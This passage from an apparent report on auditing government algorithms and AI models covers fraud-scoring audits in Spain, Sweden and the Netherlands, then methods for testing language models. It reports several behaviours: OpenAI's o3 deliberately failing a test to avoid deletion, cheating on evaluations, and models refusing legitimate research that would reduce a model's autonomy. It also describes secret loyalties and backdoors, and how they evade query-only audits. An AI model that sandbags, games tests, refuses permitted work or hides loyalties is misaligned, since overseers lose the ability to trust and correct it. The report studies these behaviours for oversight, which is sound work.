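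Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to overall results, such as New York's law requires, would have passed this system. The comparison is a little unfair, because the reassuring figure measures hiring and the worrying ones measure shortlisting. An auditor who had simply compared men's and women's shortlisting rates in 2017 would have found a gap of 6.5 percentage points. The hiring figure is also weak evidence of equality, since Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist. The audit's findings are still a good reason to check every stage and to split the results by type of job.

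By 2022 the shortlisting gap had fallen to less than 1.3 points. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. Halving both men's and women's rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's chances relative to men's did improve. Assuming equal numbers of men and women applied, the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate change that would explain the improvement, and uses the trend to argue for continuous monitoring, since a single audit in either year would have missed it.

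The most extreme disparity is in age. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the records contain none. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them while preparing the data. No ratio between recorded groups would have revealed this. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the records with the official labour force survey, which any auditor of a public service could do. But the comparison only works for traits that a survey measures, and it can't distinguish people who never applied from people the system lost.

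### Gaps in the Barcelona data

Several of the audit's other findings are much less certain. Non-binary candidates reached a shortlist in 3.51% of cases, against 11.89% for men, a ratio of 0.295. The non-binary figure represents about 10 of 285 records, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 6%. That whole range is far below the men's rate, but the size of the disadvantage is unclear. The figures on national origin are harder to use because the paper reports that 0.077% of the 242 people from outside the EU went forward to employers, which would be less than one person.

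The paper reports that 24% of records lack gender and 14.5% lack country of origin. But it also counts more than 240,000 each of men and women, which is nearly all of the 497,000 records, so the 24% presumably refers to a different set. Salary data must be incomplete too, because men's overall shortlisting rate is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. The ratio of 0.786 therefore describes only the vacancies with a recorded salary.

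The records contain nothing on candidates' skills, qualifications or experience. Galdón-Clavell rules out candidates' preferences as an explanation for the full-time gap, because analysts do the matching. Differences in experience could still explain part of the gap, as could a filter unrelated to gender. Candidates with more education reached the shortlist about 40% less often than high school graduates, possibly because analysts or employers considered them overqualified. Most of the highly educated candidates were women.

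The funding terms restricted the audit to bias and fairness, so it did not assess privacy, governance or reliability. It also could not determine how much of any disparity came from the candidate pool, the platform or the analysts.

### What the vendor knows and the agency does not

TalentClue withheld its matching and ranking logic, its signal weights, and the results of any fairness tests from both the auditor and Barcelona Activa. The agency answers to the public for the shortlists but cannot explain why the platform offered one profile and not another. TalentClue knows how the ranking works, but the agency holds the records of who reached a shortlist, so neither can assess the whole system alone. European law adds to the difficulty by placing the main duty of monitoring after sale on the vendor.

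A city has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public bodies make access to documentation, test results and operating data a condition of purchase. Canada's rule that the government must keep the right to test proprietary software would be a good model.

But the agency was responsible for most of the gaps in the Barcelona records. The platform lets analysts filter searches by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, which keywords they used, or why they left candidates off a shortlist. The agency could start logging all of this without the vendor's permission. It could also enter pairs of test profiles that differ only in age and see which ones a search returns.

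### Sweden's benefit-fraud model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency withheld information about a machine-learning model that it used from 2013 to choose which benefit recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports began asking about the agency's models in October 2021, and the agency refused its requests for three years. At one point it claimed that figures it had already published in its annual reports were confidential. The journalists then discovered that the agency's independent inspectorate had studied the model in 2018, and the inspectorate released the data at their request.

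The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 into a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of them and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases show how often each group makes mistakes when the model plays no part in the selection, so Lighthouse used them to estimate the false positive rates among all 977,730 applicants. In the table, each number is the first group's rate divided by the second's.

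| Groups | Selection rate | False positive rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below / above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The finding about women is the strongest because no choice of measure could justify the disparity. The model selected women more often than men and was wrong about them more often, although the random sample showed that they made no more mistakes. For people with a foreign background, the measures conflict. The model's flags on them were more reliable, but innocent people among them were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation.

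The agency later designed its own fairness test. A group passes the first step if its share of the selected cases is more than half and less than double its share of the random sample, and the two shares differ by no more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to a second step, which compares their share of the selections with their share of the mistakes found. Lighthouse ran the 2017 data through the test, and the model passed. Letting the audited body write the criterion risks a lenient test, and the first step of this one would have allowed the model to select nearly four times as many women as men.

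The agency did not dispute the analysis, but replied that being selected is no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That defence is weak, given what experiments have found about how officials follow advice, and because being investigated is a burden whatever the decision.

The inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the model did not meet the standard of equal treatment, but the agency had rejected the finding. Publicity had more effect. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons. The agency answered in September that it had taken the model out of use about a month earlier. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency explained that it wanted to assess whether the model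 complied with the EU's AI Act. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, so the people it had wrongly selected got no ruling.

### The Dutch student grant checks

A system can treat groups unequally without machine learning. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, looked for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. A simple rule gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. Officials then went down the ranked list and chose whom to visit.

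After journalists reported that the checks fell mostly on students with a migration background, DUO commissioned the non-profit Algorithm Audit to investigate. DUO held no data on students' origins, so the auditors could measure the effect only because the national statistics office supplied totals by origin for more than 300,000 grant recipients, rounded so that nobody could identify an individual. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) notes this tension between privacy and fairness, which arises because measuring unequal treatment may require data that privacy rules protect.

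Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin, mainly in 2014. The rule labelled the first group high-risk 2.0 times as often. Officials then selected this group for a home visit 6.2 times as often, so their selection made the disparity much larger. Among students the rule labelled high-risk, officials were 5.5 times as likely to choose those with a non-European migration background for a check.

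The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but the work instructions may have contributed to the problem, for example by excluding student houses from home visits. An auditor who tested only the rule would have found a ratio of 2.0 and missed most of the problem.

Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found nothing wrong. If both multiples are per grant recipient, visits to them found nothing wrong only about half as often as visits to students of Dutch origin. DUO could have cited that as evidence that it was choosing well, but honest students with a non-European background still faced three times the risk of a visit.

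In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) asked whether an auditor could have found the disparity without data on origin. Their tool repeatedly splits people into clusters that differ in how often the system flags them, then tests the differences on data it has set aside. For 2014 it produced three clusters, in which the rule had labelled 3%, 19% and 50% of students high-risk. Totals from the statistics office suggested that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these clusters, respectively, had a non-European background.

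The match is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because the tool sorted students by the same three facts that the rule used and so largely reproduced the rule. The clusters did not show students' origin, which came from the official totals. The tool may be more useful for a complicated model, where nobody can tell which people it penalises just by reading it. Holstege and colleagues describe it as a starting point for human experts, who would still have to decide whether a disparity is unlawful discrimination.

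The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million. It also decided to reverse every fine and repayment from the risk-based checks, because DUO had obtained the evidence unlawfully. In a letter to parliament, *Studiefinanciering* (2026), the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science accepts that the state is also liable for damages. About 12,000 students who had a visit but no penalty will be offered €500 each, and about 10,000 who had a penalty will be offered €2,000 plus interest or an individual assessment. Some of the money will go to students who did cheat. The ministry expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030.

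### When past checks shape the evidence

No one knows whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often than others. Algorithm Audit describes a magnifying-glass effect, in which officials find more misuse in a group because they check it more. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 students, and 5% of each group misuse the grant. If officials visit a random 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, they will find about 50 cases in the first and 10 in the second. Judging by those totals alone, they would think misuse was five times as common in the first group.

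An auditor can avoid that mistake by dividing by the number of visits, which gives 5% in both groups. This works only if officials choose whom to visit at random within each group. In practice they visit the students who look most suspicious, so the results are weak evidence about the rest. For the two years that Holstege and colleagues studied, DUO had reviewed only 3,179 of 298,882 students, and its random sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

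A model trained on such records can repeat the pattern. Rotterdam used one from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. In response to a records request from Lighthouse Reports, the city released its code and, after months of negotiation, the model. It refused to release the training data but accidentally left it inside a file of charts. About half of the people in that data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Age was the model's most important variable, but the data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880.

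Because the journalists had the model itself, they could test causes directly. They made two copies of the data, gave everyone a different value for one characteristic in each copy, and compared the scores. When everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone spoke it well. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of 1.7, but making everyone a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the parents' disadvantage therefore came from other characteristics that tend to go with having children, which records of decisions alone couldn't have shown.

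In Rotterdam, the journalists had the model but did not learn who in the data had broken a rule, so they could not calculate false positive rates or calibration. In Sweden, they had outcomes but no model. A public body has both and could do the full analysis at any time. Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

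Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. External auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city said its own assessments had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the variables four times. It accepted the journalists' overall findings and said it was working on a replacement.

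Recorded outcomes also depend on what officials decide to count. Sweden's agency estimated fraud by checking a random sample of applications and treating two or more wrongly paid days as intentional, although nobody had investigated the parents' intentions. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. If the agency had required four days, about 6% would have. An auditor who relies on "fraud found" in the records is using the agency's definition of fraud, and should check how the conclusions change under a different one.

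A Dutch state commission on discrimination has advised the government to stop profiling citizens with data altogether. It recommends random checks, or checks on everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Cursor's *State Commission* reports the commission's concern that filtering people by traits such as postcode or education can easily lead to unlawful discrimination. Random checks would also give auditors unbiased outcome records, but they burden innocent people too. In Rotterdam's random sample, about four in five people had broken no rule. A government that keeps a risk model could instead make a modest share of its checks random, as long as the sample is large enough to compare the groups it is worried about.

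## Testing the language models that officials use

Auditors can count the cases that a fraud model flags. When a language model helps a caseworker write a letter, it makes no single decision that auditors can score, so they have to examine the text it produces.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. A slight bias in one product could therefore affect many offices at once.

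### Framing, omission and order

Suppose a minister asks a language model for ways to clear a backlog of benefit claims. The model could present the backlog as a fraud problem or as a staffing problem. It could leave out the option of simplifying the rules, or put automation at the top of every list. Even if every sentence were accurate, the minister could still overlook the best policy.

An auditor can partly measure whether a model's briefings favor some policy options over others. Experienced officials with differing views would first list the options that a competent briefing should mention. The auditor would then ask the model for the briefing 100 times in varied wording and count how often each option appears and how often it comes first. A single briefing isn't enough, because some option always has to come first. If only 15 of the briefings mention simplifying the rules and 80 list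 automation first, the auditor can report that pattern without deciding which policy is better.

The auditor should run these tests on the version of the model that officials use. Agencies often add their own instructions, documents and filters, which can change the answers.

### How the main tests work

Prompt pairs can show how a model treats different groups of people as well as different political sides. For an assistant that summarises claimants' letters, the auditor could make two copies of each of 200 letters, changing only the name so that each copy has one typical of a different ethnic group. Graders who can't see the names then judge which summary makes the claimant look less credible. Suppose they see no difference in 160 pairs, and in the other 40 the summary is worse for the first group 28 times and for the second 12 times. If the names had no effect, a split at least that uneven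 would occur about 1.7% of the time. A language model's output also varies between runs, so the auditor should have the assistant summarise some letters twice under the same name to measure how much the summaries differ by chance.

Paired prompts that test for political bias need more care. A request to defend a tax rise and a request to defend a tax cut differ in the available evidence as well as in political side. Submitting the same bill twice and changing only the party of its sponsor is a cleaner test.

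To test for political lean, the auditor asks the model a list of contested policy questions, each in a new conversation. Graders who don't know which model wrote an answer then record whether the answer supports the left's position, the right's or both. The test is quick and easy to explain to the public, but the score depends on who chose the questions and how they worded them.

A third test gives the model an instruction that conflicts with the law. For example, an official might tell it to write that a claimant has no right of appeal when the law grants one. Before running the test, the auditor decides what a good response would be, perhaps pointing out the error and drafting the rest of the letter. Each scenario also needs a lawful version, such as a letter about a decision that really is final, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass. The auditor can then vary the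 official's seniority to check whether the model corrects a clerk but obeys a minister who gives the same unlawful instruction.

Agents need a test with several steps, because they may make mistakes in what they do rather than what they write. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, runs such a test. The test builds on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model simulates the surroundings of another. The tester writes a scenario, and an evaluator model then plays the user and makes up the results when the tested model opens a file or runs a command. If the tested model refuses or says that it may be in a test, the evaluator can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A grading model reads the transcripts, and people review those it flags.

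Souly and colleagues had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and asked for help with research that the models could quietly sabotage. They varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the work would change the tested model, and whether the model was working alone. The grader flagged some transcripts for sabotage, but every flag that people reviewed was a false alarm. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often openly refused to help, for example with research that would reduce a model's autonomy.

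Such refusals would matter in a ministry. A model that declined to draft a lawful but harsh benefits policy would be putting its own values ahead of the elected government's, but officials would at least know that it had refused. It would be much worse if the model drafted the policy badly on purpose, because officials might not notice.

To test a benefits agent, the auditor could put an error that saves the ministry money into the simulated files and check whether the agent corrects it. The auditor should inspect the files afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model can appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the test. An agent told to clear 50 cases might likewise close them without resolving them.

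### What tests of political lean have found

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer gave arguments from one side or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
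| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude in 57%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave left-leaning ones more often. Arya also leaned left, although Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built the model on conservative principles.

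The percentages are consistent with a list of 30 questions. If there were 30, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek differ by three answers, and Claude and Grok by one, so the ranking of neighbouring models means little. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to dismiss. Several developers have since released newer models, and an agency would need new results for those.

The grading scheme is harder to defend than the arithmetic. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which the scheme counts as balance. The Decoder objects that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. The federal rules for buying language models call for both truthfulness and neutrality, and a scheme that rewards two-sided answers to every question could favour neutrality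 at the expense of truth. The auditor should therefore grade questions of fact differently from questions of value.

According to Frazier and Reddie, the Post's results show that Gemini and Claude are the only leading models that answer neutrally at least half the time. They add that agencies have no guidance on how skewed a model's answers must be before they should rule it out. Claude would pass if the threshold were 50% neutral answers but fail if it were 60%.

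The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) asked several leading models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate quizzes, which voters use to find politicians who agree with them. It plotted the answers on one scale for economic policy and another for authority and freedom, and concluded that chatbots are biased and that voters should not use them for political advice. Two scales are better than one, because a model could be left-wing on taxes and strict on crime. But a quiz forces the model to choose a side, and a model that leans strongly when forced could still write a balanced briefing, which is what an official is more likely to request.

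Test results also depend on whether the tester persists after a model refuses to answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots. Most had guardrails against taking sides, but the testers could easily get round them in all but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. A tester who accepted the first refusal would have recorded many of the others as neutral.

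Ordinary users can also do the grading. Harrison (2025) reports on a Stanford study in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. This is encouraging for agencies, which can make a similar change themselves, but it also means a published score for the standard product may not apply to the version an agency has configured.

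Political answers can also go wrong in ways other than lean. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error, so more than half presumably failed on bias or sources alone. An official would want separate figures for accuracy, bias and sources, because checking the facts would not reveal a one-sided choice of sources.

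The best audit questions would come from officials' own work. A legislature's auditor could ask the model to summarize 50 recent bills and have graders from both parties mark what each summary left out. That would take longer than a quiz, but it would measure something that affects legislation.

### Loyalties that nobody has disclosed

Asking a model enough questions usually reveals a political lean, but it may not reveal a hidden objective, which is a goal the model pursues without its deployer's knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of deliberate tampering. Ideological bias worries them least, because standard tests reveal it fairly easily. The other two are backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when it encounters a particular trigger, and secret loyalties, which lead a model to advance somebody's interests wherever it can, without a trigger.

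A model might benefit its developer by helping an agency write a tender that suits the developer's products. It might benefit a foreign state by leaving that state's activities out of intelligence summaries, or benefit one minister by softening every criticism of them.

Banerjee and Aarne think that current models are not yet capable of scheming for someone across many different situations, but may be soon. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses "secret loyalty" more broadly, for any model that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure. Researchers have already built models that fit this definition. In a case the paper mentions, from July 2025, the deployed model Grok 4 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops it, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended. An auditor could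 have reported the pattern without determining whether anyone had planned it.

### What different kinds of access reveal

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model and asked several teams of auditors to find it. Teams with access to both the model's weights and its training data succeeded, but a team that could only query the model did not. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that most outside auditors also can only query the models they test.

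Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the exercise does not show whether either kind alone would have been enough. It also covered one model and a few teams, so differences in skill may explain part of the result. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that human auditors vary in ability and can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer.

AI agents don't have the second problem. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an agent audit 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it almost never revealed when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It found the behaviour about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than half the time with the best tools, which used another model to generate many varied queries.

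Tools for examining a model's internals did worse on average than the best query tools, but some revealed behaviour that conversation missed entirely. In one set of models that subtly resisted AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 88% of attempts with the best internal tool and in none without that tool. An agency that repeated the same conversations every month would probably have missed it.

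The success rates probably overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, because it could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. A public auditor who accused a vendor of nine faults that did not exist would soon lose credibility. The agent also made poor use of good evidence, sometimes ignoring a clear clue from a tool or mistaking it for an ordinary quirk.

Another experiment at Anthropic shows why people should read the transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three models trained to sabotage the company's work with two that were not. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher given two hours to identify the saboteurs classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence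 in a few transcripts was lost among thousands of others. Nobody had trained these models to hide their sabotage, so a concealed loyalty would be harder to find.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a 2026 paper, comes closer to that case. Its researchers built models of three sizes that behaved normally except under narrow conditions, when they encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of a particular politician. They then tried several query-only audits, giving the auditor different amounts of prior knowledge. An auditor who didn't know which politician a model favoured could hardly distinguish it from a normal model. Knowing the politician's identity helped, but detection remained low. Checking the training data revealed the tainted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although a larger share of the flagged examples were false alarms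 when tainted examples were scarcer.

These were fairly small models, and finding the same thing in a commercial developer's enormous training set could be much harder. Still, the results fit those of the 2025 exercise and help explain why AuditBench's results seem to conflict with them. AuditBench compared queries with tools for inspecting internals and did not give the agent the training data. For finding a narrow loyalty, training data looks like the most valuable kind of access an auditor could negotiate, but agencies rarely have it. Frazier and Reddie note that developers have no legal duty to disclose what shapes a model's character, and the White House advises agencies to avoid demanding even a model's weights where possible.

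An auditor who can only query a model can still improve on general questions by testing for loyalty to particular people or organisations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* argues that the threat is tractable because a loyalty has a specific beneficiary. The auditor can list likely beneficiaries, such as the vendor, its executives, foreign governments, the head of government and the main parties, and run the same scenario for each. For example, the auditor could ask the model to summarise an inspector's report that criticises a minister, and then the same report with a different minister's name.

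The auditor should also pose as different kinds of user. One of the models in AuditBench gave only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent discovered this when one of its tools generated messages from many kinds of user, including some who said they worked at Anthropic. A model that flattered only finance ministry staff would look normal to an auditor who never claimed to work there.

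Even thousands of queries can miss rare failures. If a loyalty affects one conversation in 100,000, an auditor who samples 3,000 at random has about a 3% chance of seeing it. If the sample shows no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which would still allow up to 1,000 bad answers in a million. Even a rate that low could matter if the affected conversations are about an election dispute or a criminal inquiry.

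### When a model recognises the test

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, concludes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example. OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test that included a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing set.

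Such behaviour seems to have been rare without a prompt of that kind, at least among models released by late 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts from the institute's past tests. The search found no model reasoning aloud about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, however, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The institute adds that models might underperform in ways its monitor can't detect.

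Souly and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests by counting how often the models mentioned during a task that they might be in one, and by asking them directly to tell test transcripts from real ones. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of the sabotage scenarios and the pre-release Opus 4.5 in only 17.1%, but Opus was slightly better at recognising those scenarios when asked. The gap between recognising a test and mentioning it was much wider for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. IAPS cites AISI figures showing that it recognised tests 80% of the time but said so in 2.3% of cases. An auditor who relied on what models say during tasks would think that test recognition was becoming less common.

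More realistic simulation makes some tests harder for models to recognise. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working patterns of a real coding assistant, then gave the simulation ordinary tasks from their own staff's use of the assistant. When models compared these transcripts with records of real use, the best model identified the test only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models still recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily because the tasks themselves were suspicious. Few people ask a coding assistant to weaken another model's tendency to preserve itself.

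A test can still be valid when the model recognises it as a test. If real users sometimes set the same task, the model may take it for a test then too and behave the same way. The result is most likely to mislead when the test contains signs, absent from real use, that nobody will be harmed or that nobody will be watching afterwards.

Government auditors have an advantage in making tests realistic, because most official work is routine. They could take requests from an agency's logs, remove personal details, change one feature and send them through the same software at ordinary times of day. A housing letter, for example, would contain few signs that it was a test. Rare and serious tasks, such as advice during a constitutional dispute, will remain hard to simulate convincingly.

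A failure in a test is stronger evidence than a pass. A model that hides a minister's misconduct in a simulation has a fault whether or not it suspected a test, but one that reports the misconduct may be honest or may have recognised the test. The auditor can gain some confidence by comparing tests of differing realism. Behaviour that gets worse as the simulation becomes more convincing would be a serious warning. A clean result should also come with an estimate of how often the model could tell that it was being tested, just as a survey result comes with a margin of error. Auditors would still have to keep checking real output after launch.

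### Who should look for loyalty to the government

Most of the American bodies able to run these tests belong to the executive branch, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the National Security Agency and agencies' own testing teams. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks these bodies have good reason to check models for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state. It doubts that they will check for loyalty to the president or another executive official, because they work for the executive branch themselves.

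The foundation also argues that the executive could obtain such loyalty without ordering it. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The executive grants export licences for chips, enforces antitrust law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. A company that depends on these decisions might train its models to please the officials who evaluate them. As a precedent, the foundation cites the Biden White House, which pressed social media platforms to remove posts that the White House called misinformation. Two lower courts found that this pressure was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was unconstitutional.

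This argument is based on motive and opportunity, and the foundation gives no example of an administration that has shaped a model's loyalties in this way. But auditors don't usually wait for proof of theft before separating the person who spends money from the person who checks the accounts, and the same precaution seems reasonable here.

The foundation wants Congress to give the job to GAO, Congress's audit office, or to a new body with similar independence. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government uses, including the commercial products in congressional offices. It would report to Congress and publish its findings where possible. Developers might welcome this, since a company under pressure to favour an official could reply that the evaluator would notice. That would be true only if the evaluator could see training data and model internals, because audits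 that only query a model are bad at detecting narrow loyalties.

A legislative evaluator would have its own weaknesses. The foundation's reasoning implies that a body that answers to Congress would have little incentive to check whether a model favours congressional leaders. It would also need clearance to test models in military use, and specialists who can earn far more at AI companies.

The main argument for using existing bodies is their expertise. Frazier and Reddie would house their proposed commission on public reasoning within CAISI because the federal government's leading AI experts work there. The president could remove members only for cause, which is meant to protect the commission's independence. Banerjee and Aarne also want existing agencies to do the work, with intelligence agencies testing developers' security, the national standards institute writing voluntary guidance, and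 the Department of Homeland Security setting up a centre where companies and agencies share information about threats.

These plans would probably produce competent tests sooner than a new institution could. But Banerjee and Aarne list four main threats (foreign states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorists) and omit the government of the day. That omission supports the foundation's point about what executive agencies would be likely to look for.

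CAISI could keep the technical testing, while GAO gained the right to see the raw results, add scenarios and repeat any test. GAO would itself run the tests for loyalty to the executive, many of which require no confidential information. For example, its staff could ask a model several hundred times to summarise the same critical report, with either the current president or a predecessor as its subject, and publish the comparison. To test for narrower loyalties, GAO would also need Congress to give it access to the training data.

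## Whether audits change public trust

If GAO published its tests of AI models for loyalty to the president, agencies could avoid biased ones. Researchers mostly use survey experiments to study whether audits would also make citizens trust government AI more. They describe a system to many people, randomly vary a detail, such as whether anybody oversees the system, and compare the answers. Most of these experiments have tested promises of oversight or certificates, which are similar to audits, rather than independent reports on government systems.

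### Promises of oversight

Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, describe two survey experiments in Belgium. All participants read about three federal AI projects, which would spot road damage, choose tax returns for inspection and track crowds at events through people's phones. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and data security.

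In the first experiment, some groups then learned that the government had hired independent data lawyers to supervise the projects. Some of these groups also read that every decision must be fully explainable and that the government may not use AI to catch citizens' minor mistakes. The second experiment tested other promises. One was that officials who understood AI would evaluate each output before anybody made a final decision. Another, which is close to an internal audit, was that civil servants would study every project for discrimination and add strict checks where the risk was high.

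Hardly any of this affected trust in the projects or support for them. The promises about discrimination and data security may have had a slight positive effect, but it was not consistent across analyses. Participants' existing attitudes were much better predictors. People who worried about privacy, or who felt that society discriminated against their group, trusted the projects less. Those who already trusted the government were more willing to let it use their data. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, cites a similar finding from a study in Thailand, where trust in government AI depended largely on trust in government overall.

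Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed officials and campaigners. The officials expected to earn trust by making each project safer, but the campaigners judged new projects by scandals they already knew about. An audit office that publishes a careful report on one system could likewise find that people judge the system by earlier scandals.

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found much larger effects in the United States. They recruited participants through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each of 294 people read 30 short descriptions of a computer program making a public decision, such as which potholes to repair or which prisoners to parole. Another 305 people read about human decision-makers. Participants used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how much they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

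Participants rated the program −26 on average when the organisation neither told citizens about it nor oversaw it, −4 when the organisation told citizens, and 9 when it hired a professional to oversee the decision. They rated decisions by people −9 on average, so they considered decisions by a program with professional oversight more legitimate than decisions by people.

Oversight mattered more for serious decisions. It added 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols and 13 for health services, compared with just telling citizens. For potholes it added only two points, which could easily be due to chance.

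Several differences between the studies could explain why one found a large effect and the other a small one. The Americans in the lowest-rated condition read that nobody oversaw the program, while the Belgian control group read nothing about safeguards and may have assumed that the usual ones existed. People may react more strongly when told that a safeguard is missing than when told that it exists. The Americans also rated 30 descriptions in a row, which made differences between the descriptions easy to notice.

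An audit report might do less for public trust than a human overseer, because it is more like an impact statement than like a professional who can step in. In a companion study of decisions by companies, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), notices and impact statements did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate.

### Certificates and who issues them

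Most citizens will never read an audit report, but they might see a certificate based on one. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Their interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy but did less to ease worries about whether the model works well. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) also found that labels increase adoption by increasing trust. Both findings are about people who can choose whether to use a product, a choice that benefit claimants usually don't have.

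Whether certificates raise trust seems to depend a lot on who issues them. In a preregistered online experiment, trust seals on AI systems had no general effect on trust, but they raised it among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Another study used conjoint experiments, in which people judge alternatives whose features vary at random. Its 203 German participants cared most about which organisation issued the certificate, and moderately about the criteria and the frequency of certification. Certificates that a company awarded itself hardly mattered to them.

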